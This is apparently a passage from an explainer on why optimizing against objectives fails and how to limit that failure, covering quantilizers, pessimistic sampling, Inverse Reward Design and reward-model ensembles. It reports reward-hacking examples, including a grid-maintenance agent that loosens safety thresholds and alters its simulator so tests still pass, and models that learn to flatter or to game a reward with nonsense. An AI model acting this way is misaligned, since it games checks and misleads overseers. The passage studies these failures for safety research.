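Designers usually respond to a failure by adding a term to the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that this can fix almost any failure someone has identified, but argue that nobody can list all possible failures in advance. Their example is an agent that maintains the software of a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

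They estimate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would bring about a safe outcome 1% of the time, the designer wants 90%, and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The objective must then contain at least

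$$10^6 \left(0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.99}\right) \approx 5.5 \text{ million bits}$$

The factor of a million is there because the agent needs safe alternatives for all the outcomes that turn out to be impossible. These numbers give less than a megabyte, which is manageable. But Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the objective would need millions or billions of alternatives.

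Their estimate assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether any other outcome is good. They also consider groups of similar outcomes, but treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences have more structure than this. For example, "do not poison anyone" excludes an enormous number of outcomes in four words. It can be this short only because the reader already knows what poisoning is, so a system that relies on this rule needs a learned concept of poisoning that stays accurate under strong search.

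The result applies to fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, whether a person wrote them or a network learned them from comparisons. It does not cover rules about the actions themselves, such as a ban on editing the simulator. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective that contains little information can be useful if the agent's optimization is weak enough.

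### Limiting how hard the system searches

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how strongly a system optimizes a score. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution causes harm with probability 0.001, the quantilizer causes harm with probability at most 0.1, even if the score favours every harmful action.

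The guarantee requires a base distribution that is already fairly safe, and a route planner or an evolved program doesn't come with one. The base distribution also has to cover whole plans, because a system that makes 100 separate choices, each with a 10% chance of harm, would almost certainly cause some. The limit applies to good plans too, so if a brilliant plan appears once in a million times in the base distribution, the system would choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

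Best-of-n has a similar limit, since n draws can make a harmful reply at most n times as likely. RLHF's target distribution can raise a reply's probability far more. The three replies in the first section had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose there is a fourth, D, that the reference model produces once in 10,000 times and the reward model wrongly scores at 10. With β = 1, the target distribution multiplies D's probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. D then makes up 44% of the replies.

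Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the exponential with a straight line:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, λ is about −0.3. D becomes only about ten times as likely and makes up 0.1% of the replies, while C still rises from 20% to 46%. The method needs only samples and scores, so it doesn't depend on how the system was trained.

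Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because it gives less credit to high scores on rare replies, where the reward model is least reliable. They prove that, unlike best-of-n, the method keeps its performance guarantee however many samples it draws. The guarantee assumes that the reward model's average squared error is small on ordinary replies, that the reference model produces good replies often enough, and that β is well chosen.

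In one test with a small reward model, best-of-8,192 made Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than the unassisted model, while pessimism made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, so pessimism seems most useful as protection against a weak score.

### Doubting the score

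*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had considered. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. The written reward gives lava no penalty, but a lava reward of −100 or +100 would have produced the same behaviour in the original setting, which had no lava. The robot therefore treats the value of lava as unknown and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it.

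This addresses a basic weakness of written objectives, which is that a search gives no weight to anything they leave out. It requires an objective that worked well in the original situations and a robot that can recognise lava as new. The robot must also plan cautiously, since a planner that averaged −100 and +100 would have no reason to avoid the lava. But a cautious robot would also avoid something harmless or valuable that the designer forgot to mention.

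An ensemble uses several reward models and averages their scores or takes the lowest. In the opening example, averaging five proxies with independent errors would raise the value of the best of 100 options from 1.8 to 2.3. If the five proxies shared half of their error variance, the value would be 2.0, and adding more proxies could not raise it above 2.05.

Reward models often share errors because they learn from similar text and the same human judgements. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining reward models into an ensemble reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. If every annotator prefers confident answers, all the reward models will probably overrate confidence. An ensemble of written objectives can have the same problem if everyone who wrote them forgot the same thing.

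### What a proof adds

Testing a guardrail on a sample of plans is weak protection against a planner that searches through many more. If one plan in a million is dangerous but wrongly approved, 1,000 random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the problem. A planner that considers 10 million plans will come across about ten such plans, and if they also achieve the task efficiently, it will tend to choose them.

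Formal verification can rule out every such plan, including those nobody has imagined, but only within its model of the world. That limit matters more under strong search, because a search can favour plans for which a learned model is wrong, as Tian and colleagues' results show.

### Trained and written objectives compared

A system that uses a learned score at run time, as in best-of-n sampling, runs a new search against that score for every reply, just as a planner does against a written objective for every plan. The table therefore lists learned scores used this way separately from preferences trained into the weights.

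| | Written objective used at run time | Learned score used at run time | Preferences trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the rule, but not the learned concepts it uses | Mostly by testing | Mostly by testing |
| Correction | Edit the rule | Retrain the scorer | Retrain the system |
| Unforeseen cases | Ignores whatever the rule omits | Generalises, sometimes wrongly | Generalises, sometimes wrongly |
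| Exposure to search | At every decision | At every decision | Mainly during training |

The clearest advantage of a written objective is that people can inspect and correct it. An engineer can see that a delivery robot's objective leaves out wet floors and add them the same day. An RLHF developer who finds a similar gap has to collect examples, train again and check that nothing else has changed. The advantage shrinks when the objective depends on a learned judgement, such as whether someone is in distress.

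Trained preferences usually work better than a written objective in cases nobody considered. A language model trained to be considerate may avoid sending a robot across a wet floor even if no example mentioned one, because it learned about slipping in pretraining. But this generalisation is hard to predict, and a model trained on people's approval can also learn to flatter them.

Neither kind of objective is inherently resistant to search. The conciseness reward described earlier was a written formula, and a model trained with GRPO still learned to satisfy it with nonsense symbols. The timing of the search matters more than the kind of objective. In RLHF, most of the search against the reward is over before release, so developers can test the finished model and discard it if it has learned a hack. A planner starts a new search for every task and may find an exploit that never appeared in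 testing.

Trained preferences lose some of this advantage when the trained model can also search. An agent that tries many approaches to a task and keeps whatever scores best is optimizing at run time, even if its general preferences came from RLHF. Developers then have to test the agent with its tools, memory and feedback, because tests of single replies don't cover this search.
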